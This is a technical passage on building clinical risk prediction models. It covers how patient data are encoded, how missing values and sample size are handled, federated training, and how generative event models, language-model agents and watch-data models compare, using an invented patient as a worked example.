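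Developers can find such faults before launch by running both feeds in parallel and comparing them column by column. In Michigan, 1,612 of the 8,070 columns differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Ötles and colleagues would also like hospitals to record what the database held at every moment, as Netflix does for its recommendation software.

### One patient, two encodings

Summary columns, the simpler of the two encodings introduced earlier, give the model one row per prediction. The table below shows Mrs Lind's row at 17:00. The trend is the slope of her readings from 08:00 to 16:00, and the baselines are invented values from a clinic visit before her operation.

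| Measurement | Latest value | Trend per hour | Change from her baseline | Hours since taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 104 | +2.5 | +32 | 1 |
| Breaths/min | 20 | +0.5 | +6 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure | 112 | −2.0 | −26 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95 | −0.25 | −2 | 1 |
| Temperature | 38.3 | +0.14 | +1.5 | 1 |
| White cells | 13.8 | missing | +6.7 | 8 |
| Creatinine | 88 | missing | +18 | 8 |

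These 28 numbers, her age and a flag for "lactate ordered, no result yet" make 30 inputs. The row includes information that NEWS2 ignores. Her systolic pressure of 112 scores 0 points, for example, but is 26 below her usual level. However, the row has only the columns that somebody thought to include, so it omits her low urine output.

To write the history as event tokens instead, developers sort all training values of each measurement into ten equally large bins, called deciles, and replace each number with its bin. With invented bins, part of Mrs Lind's sequence looks like this:

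| Time | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | `PULSE-6` `SYSTOLIC-6` `TEMP-8` |
| 10:10 | `WHITECELLS-9` `CREATININE-6` |
| 12:00 | `PULSE-8` `SYSTOLIC-5` `TEMP-10` |
| 16:00 | `PULSE-9` `SYSTOLIC-3` `TEMP-10` |
| 16:20 | `LACTATE-ORDERED` |

A history in this form keeps the order of events, and nobody has to decide in advance which trends matter. Large models such as Comet and Delphi-2M take histories in roughly this form. But sorting values into bins loses precision. Mrs Lind's temperature rose from 37.9 to 38.3 between noon and 16:00, but both values are in the top bin, so the history doesn't show the rise. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more dangerous example. Potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 are both too high and would probably share a bin, although they carry different risks to the heart.

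### Two tests of tokenization

Developers must also decide whether a test and its value share one token, how to represent elapsed time, and whether to include steps such as ordering a test. Guo and colleagues tested two options for each choice, training one model for each of the eight combinations. All were transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, with the same core design. Each learned to predict the next token in the Toronto children's records. The team then froze the models and used logistic regression to predict 74 outcomes, such as transfusions, abnormal blood results and death, from each model's internal summary of a patient.

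| Better option | Alternative | Mean gain in AUROC | Tasks improved | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token for test and value | Separate tokens | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | 39.5% less |
| Patient's age in days attached to each token | Extra tokens for time gaps | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | 9.6% less |
| Order, collection and result as separate events | Result only | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | 35.6% more |

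Putting a test and its value in one token helps because a bin number is meaningless by itself. "Decile 9" means high blood sugar after glucose but suggests failing kidneys after creatinine. With separate tokens, the model has to learn every such pairing from limited data. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues removed all the values, and the two encodings performed equally well. Putting the values back improved the results only with shared tokens. Shared tokens also shorten the sequence, so more history fits into the model, but giving both encodings the same amount of history didn't change the gap between them.

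Elapsed time mattered surprisingly little. A model given only the order of events scored within 0.003 of the model that also had ages, and did better than the model that had tokens marking the time gaps between events.

When the team applied the frozen models to adults at a Boston hospital, nearly 70% of the hospital's codes had no match in the Toronto vocabulary. The advantage of shared tokens was still 0.008. The other two advantages disappeared, perhaps because the age-based timing reflected a population of children and the order-to-result steps one hospital's routines.

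Lee and colleagues trained 156 models on adult admissions to the same Boston hospital. They compared 26 ways of preparing the data, using two network designs and three random starting points for each. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 17 yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or starting on a ventilator, and 20 numerical ones, such as the lowest pulse, over the next 24 hours.

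Shared tokens again performed better, with clear gains in six of eight groups of outcomes. The gains were largest for numerical forecasts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual lowest heart rate rose from 0.445 to 0.694. Results did not consistently improve with 20, 30 or 100 bins instead of ten, or with bin edges placed at the limits of the normal range. A method that kept the exact numbers, by scaling one shared "number" token, did worse in all eight groups. The loss of precision that worried Lee and colleagues therefore did not appear to harm average results, though worse predictions for a few patients with extreme values might barely change an average.

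A third experiment used data converted to the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format (CLIF), a standard in which experts have chosen and merged the codes that matter in intensive care. The conversion cut the number of training tokens by 71.4% and the vocabulary by 97.8%. Results improved in four of the eight groups and got worse in two.

Together, the studies support starting with ten bins, shared tokens and no gap tokens. They are less helpful on how a ward engine should handle timing, because both predicted each outcome from one fixed point in a stay, such as midnight or hour 24. An engine that updates all day may need to account for the age of a reading, such as a latest pulse taken six hours ago.

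### What a missing value can reveal

At 17:00 the engine has the order for Mrs Lind's lactate test but not the result. The order alone suggests that a clinician suspects a problem. This is an example of informative missingness, in which whether and when staff measure something provides information about the patient, even without the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used single laboratory tests to predict which of 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival better than the result did.

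Among patients whose white cell count was normal in a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Three-year survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when their count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they think a patient is sick. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

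*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which Yang and colleagues cite, goes further by leaving out test results altogether. It used billing data from about 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals. Its fullest model received basic facts about the patient and provider, plus a list of everything the hospital had charged for on the first day. For a patient with a heart attack, the list might include a chest X-ray, two troponin tests, aspirin and a lactate test. The paper compared this model with published ones that used full records from two hospitals.

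| Outcome | First-day charges, AUROC | Full records, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough because the hospitals differed, and the charges often covered much less than 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first beat these figures. They also describe how such a model can mislead when a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test that comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered.

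The same dependence can cause missed events, since a patient whom nobody measures gives the engine little to work with.

### Filling gaps or leaving them

The crudest way to deal with gaps is to drop patients with incomplete records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with severe illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with drug orders. A developer who insists on complete records therefore keeps mostly sick patients, and the engine may then overestimate everyone else's risk.

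Other methods keep the patient and deal with the gap. For Mrs Lind's blood tests at 17:00, they would work as follows.

| Method | What the engine receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a typical value | Lactate 1.2 | It looks the same as a measured normal result |
| Estimate it from her other values | Lactate 1.9, say | The estimate comes from patients who had the test, who tend to be sicker |
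| Carry the last value forward | Creatinine 88, from 09:00 | An old value passes for a new one unless its age is included |
| Add a missingness indicator | "Lactate ordered, no result" | The engine learns the staff's ordering habits |
| Use a model that accepts gaps | A blank, or no token | The engine learns the same habits less visibly |

The first three methods are forms of imputation. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes an elaborate version. A separate transformer fills in whichever of 39 blood tests are missing, and then a second model makes the prediction. The second model still receives some information about what staff had measured.

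Many decision-tree methods accept missing values directly. When a tree splits patients by lactate, the algorithm sends those without a result down whichever branch fits the training labels better. In a model that reads token sequences, these patients have no lactate token. Either way, the model can learn from the absence, so deleting the indicator column does not make an engine independent of the staff's behaviour.

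Indicators and gap-tolerant models work well as long as staff keep ordering tests for the same reasons. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, doctors ordered lactate for 60, of whom 28 had or developed sepsis. An engine that used only whether lactate was ordered would estimate a risk of 47% for patients with an order and 1.3% for the rest. If the hospital then made lactate a routine test for everyone, the engine would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 47%. It would therefore predict 467 cases, while the true number would still be 40. Developers can check for this weakness by comparing versions of the engine trained with and without information on test orders and missing data.

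Imputation can also leak future data into a prediction. If a developer fills in Mrs Lind's pulse at 14:00 by drawing a straight line between her noon and 16:00 readings, the 14:00 prediction uses a reading that the nurse had not yet taken.

### Adding data from a watch

In smartwatch data, a day with zero steps may mean that the owner was in bed or that the watch was on its charger. Replacing missing days with zeros makes the two look the same. A heart-rate signal helps tell them apart, because a watch on a charger has no pulse to measure.

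In *Beyond the Clinic*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data from All of Us, a US research programme in which some participants had linked a Fitbit to their health records. They counted a day as valid only if it had at least four hours of recorded sleep, a heart rate between 30 and 240 beats per minute, and sleep stages that roughly added up to the total sleep time. At least half of a person's days had to be valid. They did not fill in missing days, and they summarised the best-covered 180-day window from the year before the prediction.

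Rules like these also exclude people who charge their watch overnight and nights when someone slept for only three hours. Those exclusions could matter for predicting depression or anxiety.

Adding the watch data improved prediction for all ten diseases in the study. On average the AUROC rose by 0.089, which the paper gives as 8.9%. These are five of the ten:

| Disease | Best model using records only | Watch summaries only | Best model using both |
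|---|---|---|---|
| High blood lipids | 0.691 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.873 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Major depression | 0.767 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Heart failure | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.881 |

Simple summaries such as averages and trends mostly worked better than a general-purpose neural network for time series. With watch data alone, they predicted eight of the ten diseases better.

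The gain may well be smaller in practice. For people who developed a disease, Wang and colleagues set the prediction time one day before the first sign of it in the record. For everyone else, they set it one day before the person's last entry. Neither date is known in advance when an engine is used on real patients, and a similar design inflated the score of the fixed-time sepsis model described earlier. The two groups' data may also come from different years, when people had different watches and habits. Watch data alone predicted high blood lipids, which usually cause no symptoms, much better than the medical record did. This is a little suspicious, although activity and weight could explain some of it.

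The comparison also favours the combination because it set the best of six combined models against the best of two that used records only. The test groups were small, with 487 people for depression, about 72 of whom developed it. The gains for diabetes and several other diseases are too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the gain of 0.019 for heart failure could easily be noise.

### How many patients are enough

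An engine with too little training data learns chance patterns. Its predictions then come out too extreme for new patients, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In 2020 Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, set out how to work out a minimum. One of their criteria limits this overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

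Here n is the number of patients or encounters, and p is the number of parameters, the weights the model has to learn. S is the shrinkage factor. A value of 0.9 means the developer accepts effects about 10% too strong. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the developer expects the model to explain. Its highest possible value is low when events are rare, about 0.25 at an event rate of 3.3%. A cautious developer might assume 15% of that maximum, or 0.0378.

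Mrs Lind's row has 30 inputs, so a logistic regression with one weight for each would have p = 30:

n = 30 / ((0.9 − 1) × ln(1 − 0.0378/0.9)) = 30 / (0.1 × 0.0429) ≈ 7,000

At 3.3%, that means about 230 events. Accepting only 5% overfitting instead of 10% would roughly double the number of encounters needed. Scoring the same patients every hour would not help much, because 24 rows from one patient contain far less information than one row from each of 24 patients.

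The formula gives a minimum for ordinary regression. Flexible models, such as decision trees and neural networks, need more data because they also learn where to place cut-offs and which inputs to combine, and chance patterns in the data can influence each of those choices. If a tree divides the 7,000 encounters by five successive yes-or-no questions, it produces 32 groups averaging about 220 encounters and seven events each. Three events more or fewer, which can easily happen by luck, would move a group's estimated risk from 3.3% to about 4.6% or 1.9%.

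The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data a flexible model needs, so developers have to test whether they have enough. They can train the same model on larger and larger samples to see whether its results keep improving. They can also train it on several samples of the same size and compare the risks it gives the same patient. If one version gives Mrs Lind a 5% risk and another gives her 20%, the sample is too small for decisions about her, even if the AUROC is high.

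### When hospitals cannot pool their records

A small hospital may never collect enough events of its own to train a model, and privacy rules may stop it from combining its records with those of other hospitals. Federated training lets hospitals train a model together without sharing records. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients and sends only the model's weights to a central server. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and returns the result for another round. The weights can sometimes still reveal details about individual patients.

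The hospitals still have to agree on a format first. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used data on 122,251 hospital stays that involved intensive care, from three US health systems. Experts had already converted the data to the CLIF format. They took the vocabulary and the decile boundaries from one system and applied them to all three. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, such as death, low blood pressure or the need for a ventilator.

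The team was able to pool these particular records, so it could measure how much performance federation loses. The two averaging methods had AUROCs 0.010 to 0.024 lower than a model trained on the pooled data, and five to ten rounds gave nearly all the benefit. But a more complicated averaging method, which adapts the size of each update, lowered the AUROC by 0.132 to 0.168.

Federation made almost no difference for hospitals with plenty of data. Compared with a model trained only on a system's own patients, the better federated model changed AUROC by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 across the three systems. Even pooling all the data raised the average AUROC by only 0.013. Burkhart and colleagues think the main obstacle is that hospitals differ in their patients, treatment and record-keeping, which makes other hospitals' data less useful. Federation helped most where local data were scarce. A model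 trained at the other two systems generally beat a local model until the local one had about 3,000 training examples.

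## Choosing and training the model

Once developers have built the histories, they can write the learning problem in one line:

risk = P(event between t and t + h | history up to t)

Here t is the prediction time, h is the horizon and the vertical bar means "given". With a 12-hour horizon, the engine uses the data available on Mrs Lind at 17:00 to estimate the chance that sepsis begins by 05:00. Developers can choose among five families of model.

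| Family | Input | Training | Output | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Summary columns | Fit the labels | One risk | People must design the columns |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Summary columns, gaps allowed | Fit the labels | One risk | The same, plus more data |
| Supervised sequence network | Event tokens | Fit the labels | One risk | Many labelled histories, specialised processors |
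| Generative event model | Event tokens | Predict the next event | Event rates or simulated futures | Very large record collections, often many simulations per patient |
| Language-model agent | Notes, readings, record searches | Mostly general text, sometimes patient outcomes | An answer, an alert or a probability | Repeated runs of a large model, invented facts |

### Models that read summary columns

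Logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then converts the total, z, into a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The example below uses three of Mrs Lind's columns and invented weights.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.00 |
| Pulse above her baseline | 32 | 0.03 | +0.96 |
| Systolic pressure below her baseline | 26 | 0.02 | +0.52 |
| Lactate ordered, no result yet | 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
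| Total | | | −1.52 |

A total of −1.52 gives a risk of 18%. Without the lactate order, it would be 7%.

Training finds the weights. For each past case, the algorithm computes a penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If Mrs Lind develops sepsis, the penalty is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. If she doesn't, it is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the total penalty is as low as possible. A confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty, so a model can't achieve a low total by making its probabilities too extreme. Most of the models below learn from some version of this penalty.

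Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its inputs. A pulse 32 beats above baseline adds 0.96 to the total whether blood pressure is steady or falling, unless a developer creates an extra column for the combination.

Gradient-boosted trees find combinations of patient characteristics that predict illness, without developers having to specify them. The algorithm starts by assigning every patient the same risk, then fits a small tree of yes-or-no questions to the errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the estimates, fits another tree to the remaining errors, and repeats. Developers stop the process when results on a separate group of patients, the validation set, no longer improve. eCARTv5 uses this method.

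Both methods are cheap to run, but developers normally have to train a separate model for each outcome.

### Networks that read the sequence

A supervised sequence network takes the event tokens directly, so nobody has to design columns. In a transformer, each token becomes a list of numbers. Successive layers update each list with information from other events in the history, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A final layer turns the result into a risk. Training minimizes the same penalty as in logistic regression.

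The drawback is that the network must learn what every code means from the labelled cases alone. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer trained this way with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. XGBoost received only a count of how often each token appeared in the history, not the tokens' order. It still generally did better, and it needed less computation. More data may explain part of its advantage, since the trees could use up to 5 million histories per task, while the transformer's training covered 1.28 million samples.

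Developers can pretrain a network on unlabelled histories, usually by hiding some events and training the network to fill them in. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?*, trained networks to predict a numerical summary of the hidden events instead, hoping this would reduce the influence of routine entries. Filling in the events themselves worked better on all four of their tasks. For predicting death in hospital, it gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.841 to 0.870 for three versions of the summary method.

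### Delphi-2M and its event rates

Generative event models learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, so a single model can cover many outcomes. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model of this kind that predicts long-term disease risk. It was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It uses the age at which each diagnosis first appeared, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, and covers more than 1,000 diseases and death.

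Delphi-2M adapts GPT-2, an early language model. A language model needs information about each word's position in a text, but a patient's third diagnosis means something different at 30 than at 70. Delphi-2M therefore replaces position with age, which it represents with sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. The network learns how to combine these waves.

For each possible next event j, the model gives a rate per day, λⱼ. The sum of all the rates, Λ, determines how soon something happens, and each event's share of the sum determines what it is:

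P(next event is j) = λⱼ / Λ

P(next event comes within d days) = 1 − e^(−Λd)

If one event has a rate of 0.02 a day and all events together have a rate of 0.5 a day, that event has a 0.02 / 0.5 = 4% chance of being next. The chance that any event occurs within a day is 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39.3%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1.6% that this event is next and occurs within a day. Using the event's own rate alone would give 1 − e^(−0.02) = 2.0%, which is higher because it includes cases in which another event comes first, after which the model would calculate new rates.

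Training penalises errors in both the type of event and its timing. If event j occurs after T days, the two penalties add up to:

penalty = ΛT − ln λⱼ

In the example, an event after one day would give a loss of 0.5 − ln 0.02 = 4.4. The first term raises the loss when the model predicts high rates for the time when nothing happened, and the second lowers it when the model predicts a high rate for the event that happened.

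These formulas treat the rates as constant until the next event, which would be a poor assumption for someone who goes 20 years without a new diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues therefore inserted "no event" tokens at random, on average one every five years, so that the model updates its rates as the person ages.

Delphi-2M has only 2.2 million parameters. The team tried other sizes and found that about 2 million was best for this amount of data. The model's average AUROC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76, and it fell to 0.70 when the model had only information from at least 10 years before the diagnosis. These figures come from comparisons between people of the same sex and similar age, so they are not inflated by the higher rate of illness among old people.

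Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established clinical scores, and predicted death better than they did. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Delphi-2M had no blood test data. Doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, so a high value may mean that a patient already has the disease but the record doesn't show it yet.

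Predicting one person's exact future is much harder than ranking people by risk. In simulations of people's lives from age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. The model also can't help with Mrs Lind's evening, because its data include no vital signs and record each disease only once.

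### Comet and its simulated futures

Comet, built by Epic Systems, Microsoft and Yale, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Waxler and colleagues trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The events include diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures and visits. Comet has versions with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters.

Comet gives a probability for every possible next token, including tokens for stretches of time such as "3–6 months". The computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process until it has simulated a possible future. It does this many times for each patient. The risk is the share of futures in which the event occurs:

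risk = futures with the event within the horizon / (futures with the event + futures that reach the horizon without it)

Each simulation has a limited number of tokens and may stop before the horizon. Suppose that 2 of 20 futures contain the event, 14 reach the horizon without it and 4 stop early without it. The formula excludes those 4 and gives 2 / 16 = 12.5%. This can overstate the risk because it ignores the event-free time before they stopped. Waxler and colleagues want later versions to reach the horizon every time.

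The team tested Comet on 78 tasks. The largest version generally matched or beat the best model trained for each task, without being trained on the task itself. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model.

Task-specific models still had higher AUROCs than Comet in two areas. They did better for every diagnosis predicted in patients being treated for high blood lipids, which the team could not explain, and in five of six tests of predicting a new disease in the general population. Comet had the higher AUPRC in all six of those tests.

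The comparison with XGBoost probably favours Comet, which represents a laboratory result as two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile. XGBoost received only token counts, so its input could show that a patient had a creatinine test and that some result was in the top decile, but not that the creatinine was high. It would probably have done better with columns like those in Mrs Lind's row.

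On a hospital ward, Comet is limited more by its inputs than by its accuracy. The published version does not use vital signs, nursing notes or records of doses given. It also dates laboratory results from when the blood was taken, so anyone using it in real time must check that each result was already available when the prediction was made.

### What rare events cost to simulate

A risk estimated from a limited number of random futures contains random error. Its standard error, the typical size of that error, is:

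standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the model's true risk for the patient and n is the number of futures. For a risk of 2%:

| Futures | Standard error | Chance that no future contains the event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 percentage points | 67% |
| 60 | 1.8 percentage points | 30% |
| 784 | 0.5 percentage points | almost none |

With 20 simulated futures per patient, the only possible risk estimates are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and two-thirds of patients with a 2% risk would get an estimate of 0%. Reducing the error to half a percentage point takes about 780 futures per estimate. A 20-bed unit that updated every patient's estimate hourly would then need about 376,000 futures a day.

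Comet's tests of new disease used 60 simulated futures per patient, and fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease. With 60 futures, a patient with a 0.5% risk gets an estimate of zero 74% of the time, and one with a 2% risk gets zero 30% of the time. When both get zero, the model can't rank them. This may explain why Comet did worse than the comparison models on AUROC but better on AUPRC, which depends more on the highest-ranked patients. Waxler and colleagues suspect the same cause, and found that these tasks were especially sensitive to the number of futures.

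*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) proposes two ways to get finer estimates from fewer simulated futures. The simpler one, SCOPE, adds up the probabilities that the model gave the event at each step of a simulated future. Suppose the event had chances of 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.1% at three successive steps but never occurred. SCOPE records 1.9% for that future, while plain counting records zero. The other method, REACH, comes with a proof that its estimates vary less than those of SCOPE or plain counting for the same number of futures.

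Neither method helps if the simulated futures are unrealistic, and longer ones tend to be less realistic. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes 14-day simulations for 670 patients. The gap between simulated and real event frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew by about 0.04 each time the number of simulated events doubled.

Developers can also avoid simulation. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, trained a network called RAVEN to predict all the events of a patient's next visit at once, given the date of that visit. To estimate a patient's two-year risk of a disease, they set the next visit two years ahead and compute the disease's probability in a single calculation. They used records from about 1.29 million patients in New York and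 tested predictions for seven diseases.

| Model | Average AUROC, 2 years | Average AUROC, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, one calculation | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| Best of three models using 64 simulated futures | 0.662 | 0.659 |
| MedGemma, a medical language model, without further training | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Pretrained network, trained further for each disease | 0.767 | 0.757 |

Raising the number of simulated futures to 256 did not close the gap. But the simulating models did not include Comet, which was trained on about 90 times as many patients. The network trained separately for each disease also had a higher average AUPRC than RAVEN at both horizons.

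Gao and colleagues point out that a model can score well by repeating what is already in the record, because chronic diagnoses recur from visit to visit. They gave repeated events less weight in training. In testing, they left out anyone who already had the disease or developed it within a year of the prediction.

One team found that larger networks eventually overfitted its data, and settled on 144 million parameters. Comet, which was trained on far more data, kept improving up to 1 billion parameters. A hospital that copies the size of a published model without a similar amount of data is likely to get worse results than it would with a smaller model.

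### Models for watch data

Watches produce many readings but few labels, which makes pretraining attractive. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's wearable behaviour model (WBM), which was trained on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people. It uses 27 measures, such as steps, resting heart rate and walking speed, that Apple devices calculate from their sensor readings.

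Each week becomes a table with 168 hourly rows, 27 columns for the measures and 27 more that mark missing values. Gaps are filled with the average across all participants. This worked better than two more elaborate methods. The network is trained to give similar numerical summaries to two weeks from the same person and different ones to weeks from different people. A linear model then uses the summary for each task.

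The team compared WBM with a baseline that used the averages and variability of the same 27 measures, plus age, sex and body mass index. WBM did better on 39 of 47 questions about past illnesses and medication, but the median gain in AUROC on those was only 0.017. It helped more with temporary changes, such as weeks with a respiratory infection, for which its AUROC was 0.749 against the baseline's 0.632. For diabetes, a model that used the watch's raw optical pulse signal had an AUROC of 0.829, against 0.765 for WBM.

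These tasks detect conditions that people have or have had. Erturk and colleagues state that WBM is not designed to forecast future health, so its scores don't address the learning problem described at the start of this section.

Apple did not release the model, so *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it from the published description. The paper did the same for Google's LSM-2, which learns by filling in hidden stretches of minute-by-minute data, and compared both models with simpler methods on open data from 11,894 people. The scores below are average reductions in error relative to a linear model.

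| Model | All 32 tasks | Medical conditions and risks |
|---|---|---|
| LSM-2, rebuilt | 16.5% | −1.3% |
| XGBoost with 495 hand-designed features | 12.3% | −1.8% |
| Apple's WBM, rebuilt | 5.3% | −2.6% |
| Linear model | 0 | 0 |

Overall, carefully tuned XGBoost came close to the best pretrained model. For medical conditions, no model beat the linear one, but the comparison was partly unfair because only the linear model received age, sex and body mass index, which matter for most diseases.

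The low score for Apple's design, WBM, also needs careful interpretation, because the rebuilt version learned from only 2–3% as many hours of data as the original. It needed weeks with enough wear time, and 62.7% of the test cases had no such weeks, so the team used the linear model's predictions for those. LSM-2 still did much better on the cases WBM could handle. Much of LSM-2's strength came from finely detailed data. When the team trained it on hourly data from the smaller group of people used to train WBM, its overall score fell from 16.6% to 4.5%.

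These 32 tasks don't test whether a model can predict future illness either, because participants reported their own conditions without dates of diagnosis. OpenMHC has a separate forecasting test, but it covers only the next 24 hours of watch readings. Half of the participants contributed about eight days of data or less. OpenMHC's most useful lesson for a developer is to build the XGBoost version before paying for anything larger.

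### Training a language model on outcomes

Language models can use nursing notes such as "doesn't feel right", which most of the models above leave out. But language models have learned from general text, and the probabilities they output may not match how often events occur.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) describes training a language model to give better probabilities. The researchers took the notes from 702 hospital admissions and cut each record at a random moment. Another language model used only the notes before the cut to write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator. It then answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions with known answers.

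The base model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. Training left those parameters unchanged and adjusted a small set of additional weights. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the true answer, which is the loss used in logistic regression with the sign reversed.

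| Model | AUROC | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| Same 25% risk for every question | | | 0.200 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Before training, the open model scored hardly better than giving everyone the same risk. Training brought it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger general model from 2025.

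The test had only 500 questions, so the small lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance. A model also wrote and answered the questions, so any errors it made would affect the labels. The paper doesn't compare the language model with boosted trees on the same patients, a comparison a hospital would need before choosing it.

### An agent that watches intensive-care patients

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a record or calculate a score, and decide what to do next. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, tested an agent system called ICUGuardian. Its five agents share a memory of earlier findings, treatments and alerts. One plans what to monitor, one tracks the patient's state, one proposes alerts, one answers questions and one writes summaries every 12 hours. A conventional program checks the shared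 memory and blocks repeat alerts about a problem unless it gets worse or returns.

The team replayed 100 past intensive-care stays hour by hour, showing the system only what was in the record at that time. In one task, the system had to predict 61 treatments, such as starting a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure.

| System | Treatments anticipated | Alerts per treatment anticipated |
|---|---|---|
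| ICUGuardian, using the Qwen3.5 language model | 78.7% | 5.6 |
| Single agent using GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 14.6 |
| Single agent using Qwen3.5 | 41.0% | 35.0 |
| Hand-written rules and trained models, including boosted trees | 23.0–49.2% | 35.6–128.3 |

The same language model did far better with the shared memory and division of work than it did alone. Removing any one of three parts made results worse: the planning, the updates to the patient's state, or the control of repeated alerts. The alert control is an ordinary program that developers could also attach to a boosted-tree engine, so the table doesn't show that language models are inherently better at limiting alerts.

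ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven of those cases, its output identified the problem but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment. Of its 271 alerts, 195 had no matching treatment that counted in the test, though some of these alerts may have been reasonable. In 128 cases the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay, but 83 of those alerts came when a relevant measurement was abnormal.

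Three intensive-care doctors reviewed 46 alerts and judged the timing appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments. The team had paired each alert with a treatment the patient received, so the review can't show how doctors would judge the many alerts with no matching treatment. The stays also contained more events than usual, and replaying old records can't show how staff would respond to the alerts.

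ICUGuardian outputs a decision on whether to alert, with reasons, but not the probability of an event within a fixed period. A hospital therefore can't check the system's calibration or adjust a single threshold to trade missed events against false alarms, as it can with eCARTv5.

### Chatbots and ten years of watch data

Consumer chatbots now accept smartwatch histories directly. In January 2026, a reporter gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the chatbot gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low.

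The grade was also unstable, as PhoneArena reports that the same data later received a B. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* reports that both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude relied heavily on the watch's fitness estimates, which doctors treat with caution.

A context history should include the device that took the measurements. ChatGPT treated changes in a reporter's resting heart rate as a warning sign, but nextpit reports that the changes coincided with the reporter's switches to new watch models with better sensors. A developer can prevent this error by recording each change of device as an event and calculating a new baseline after it.

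This test covered one person and relied on his doctor's opinion rather than an outcome. Schuetz and colleagues ran a more systematic test, though not of the consumer products. They gave watch data to several of Google's Gemini models, with either no examples or a few. The models generally did worse than the simpler methods on the OpenMHC tasks.

### Matching the model to the data

The evidence favours starting with the simplest model that can use the available data and moving to a larger one only if it predicts better on the same patients.

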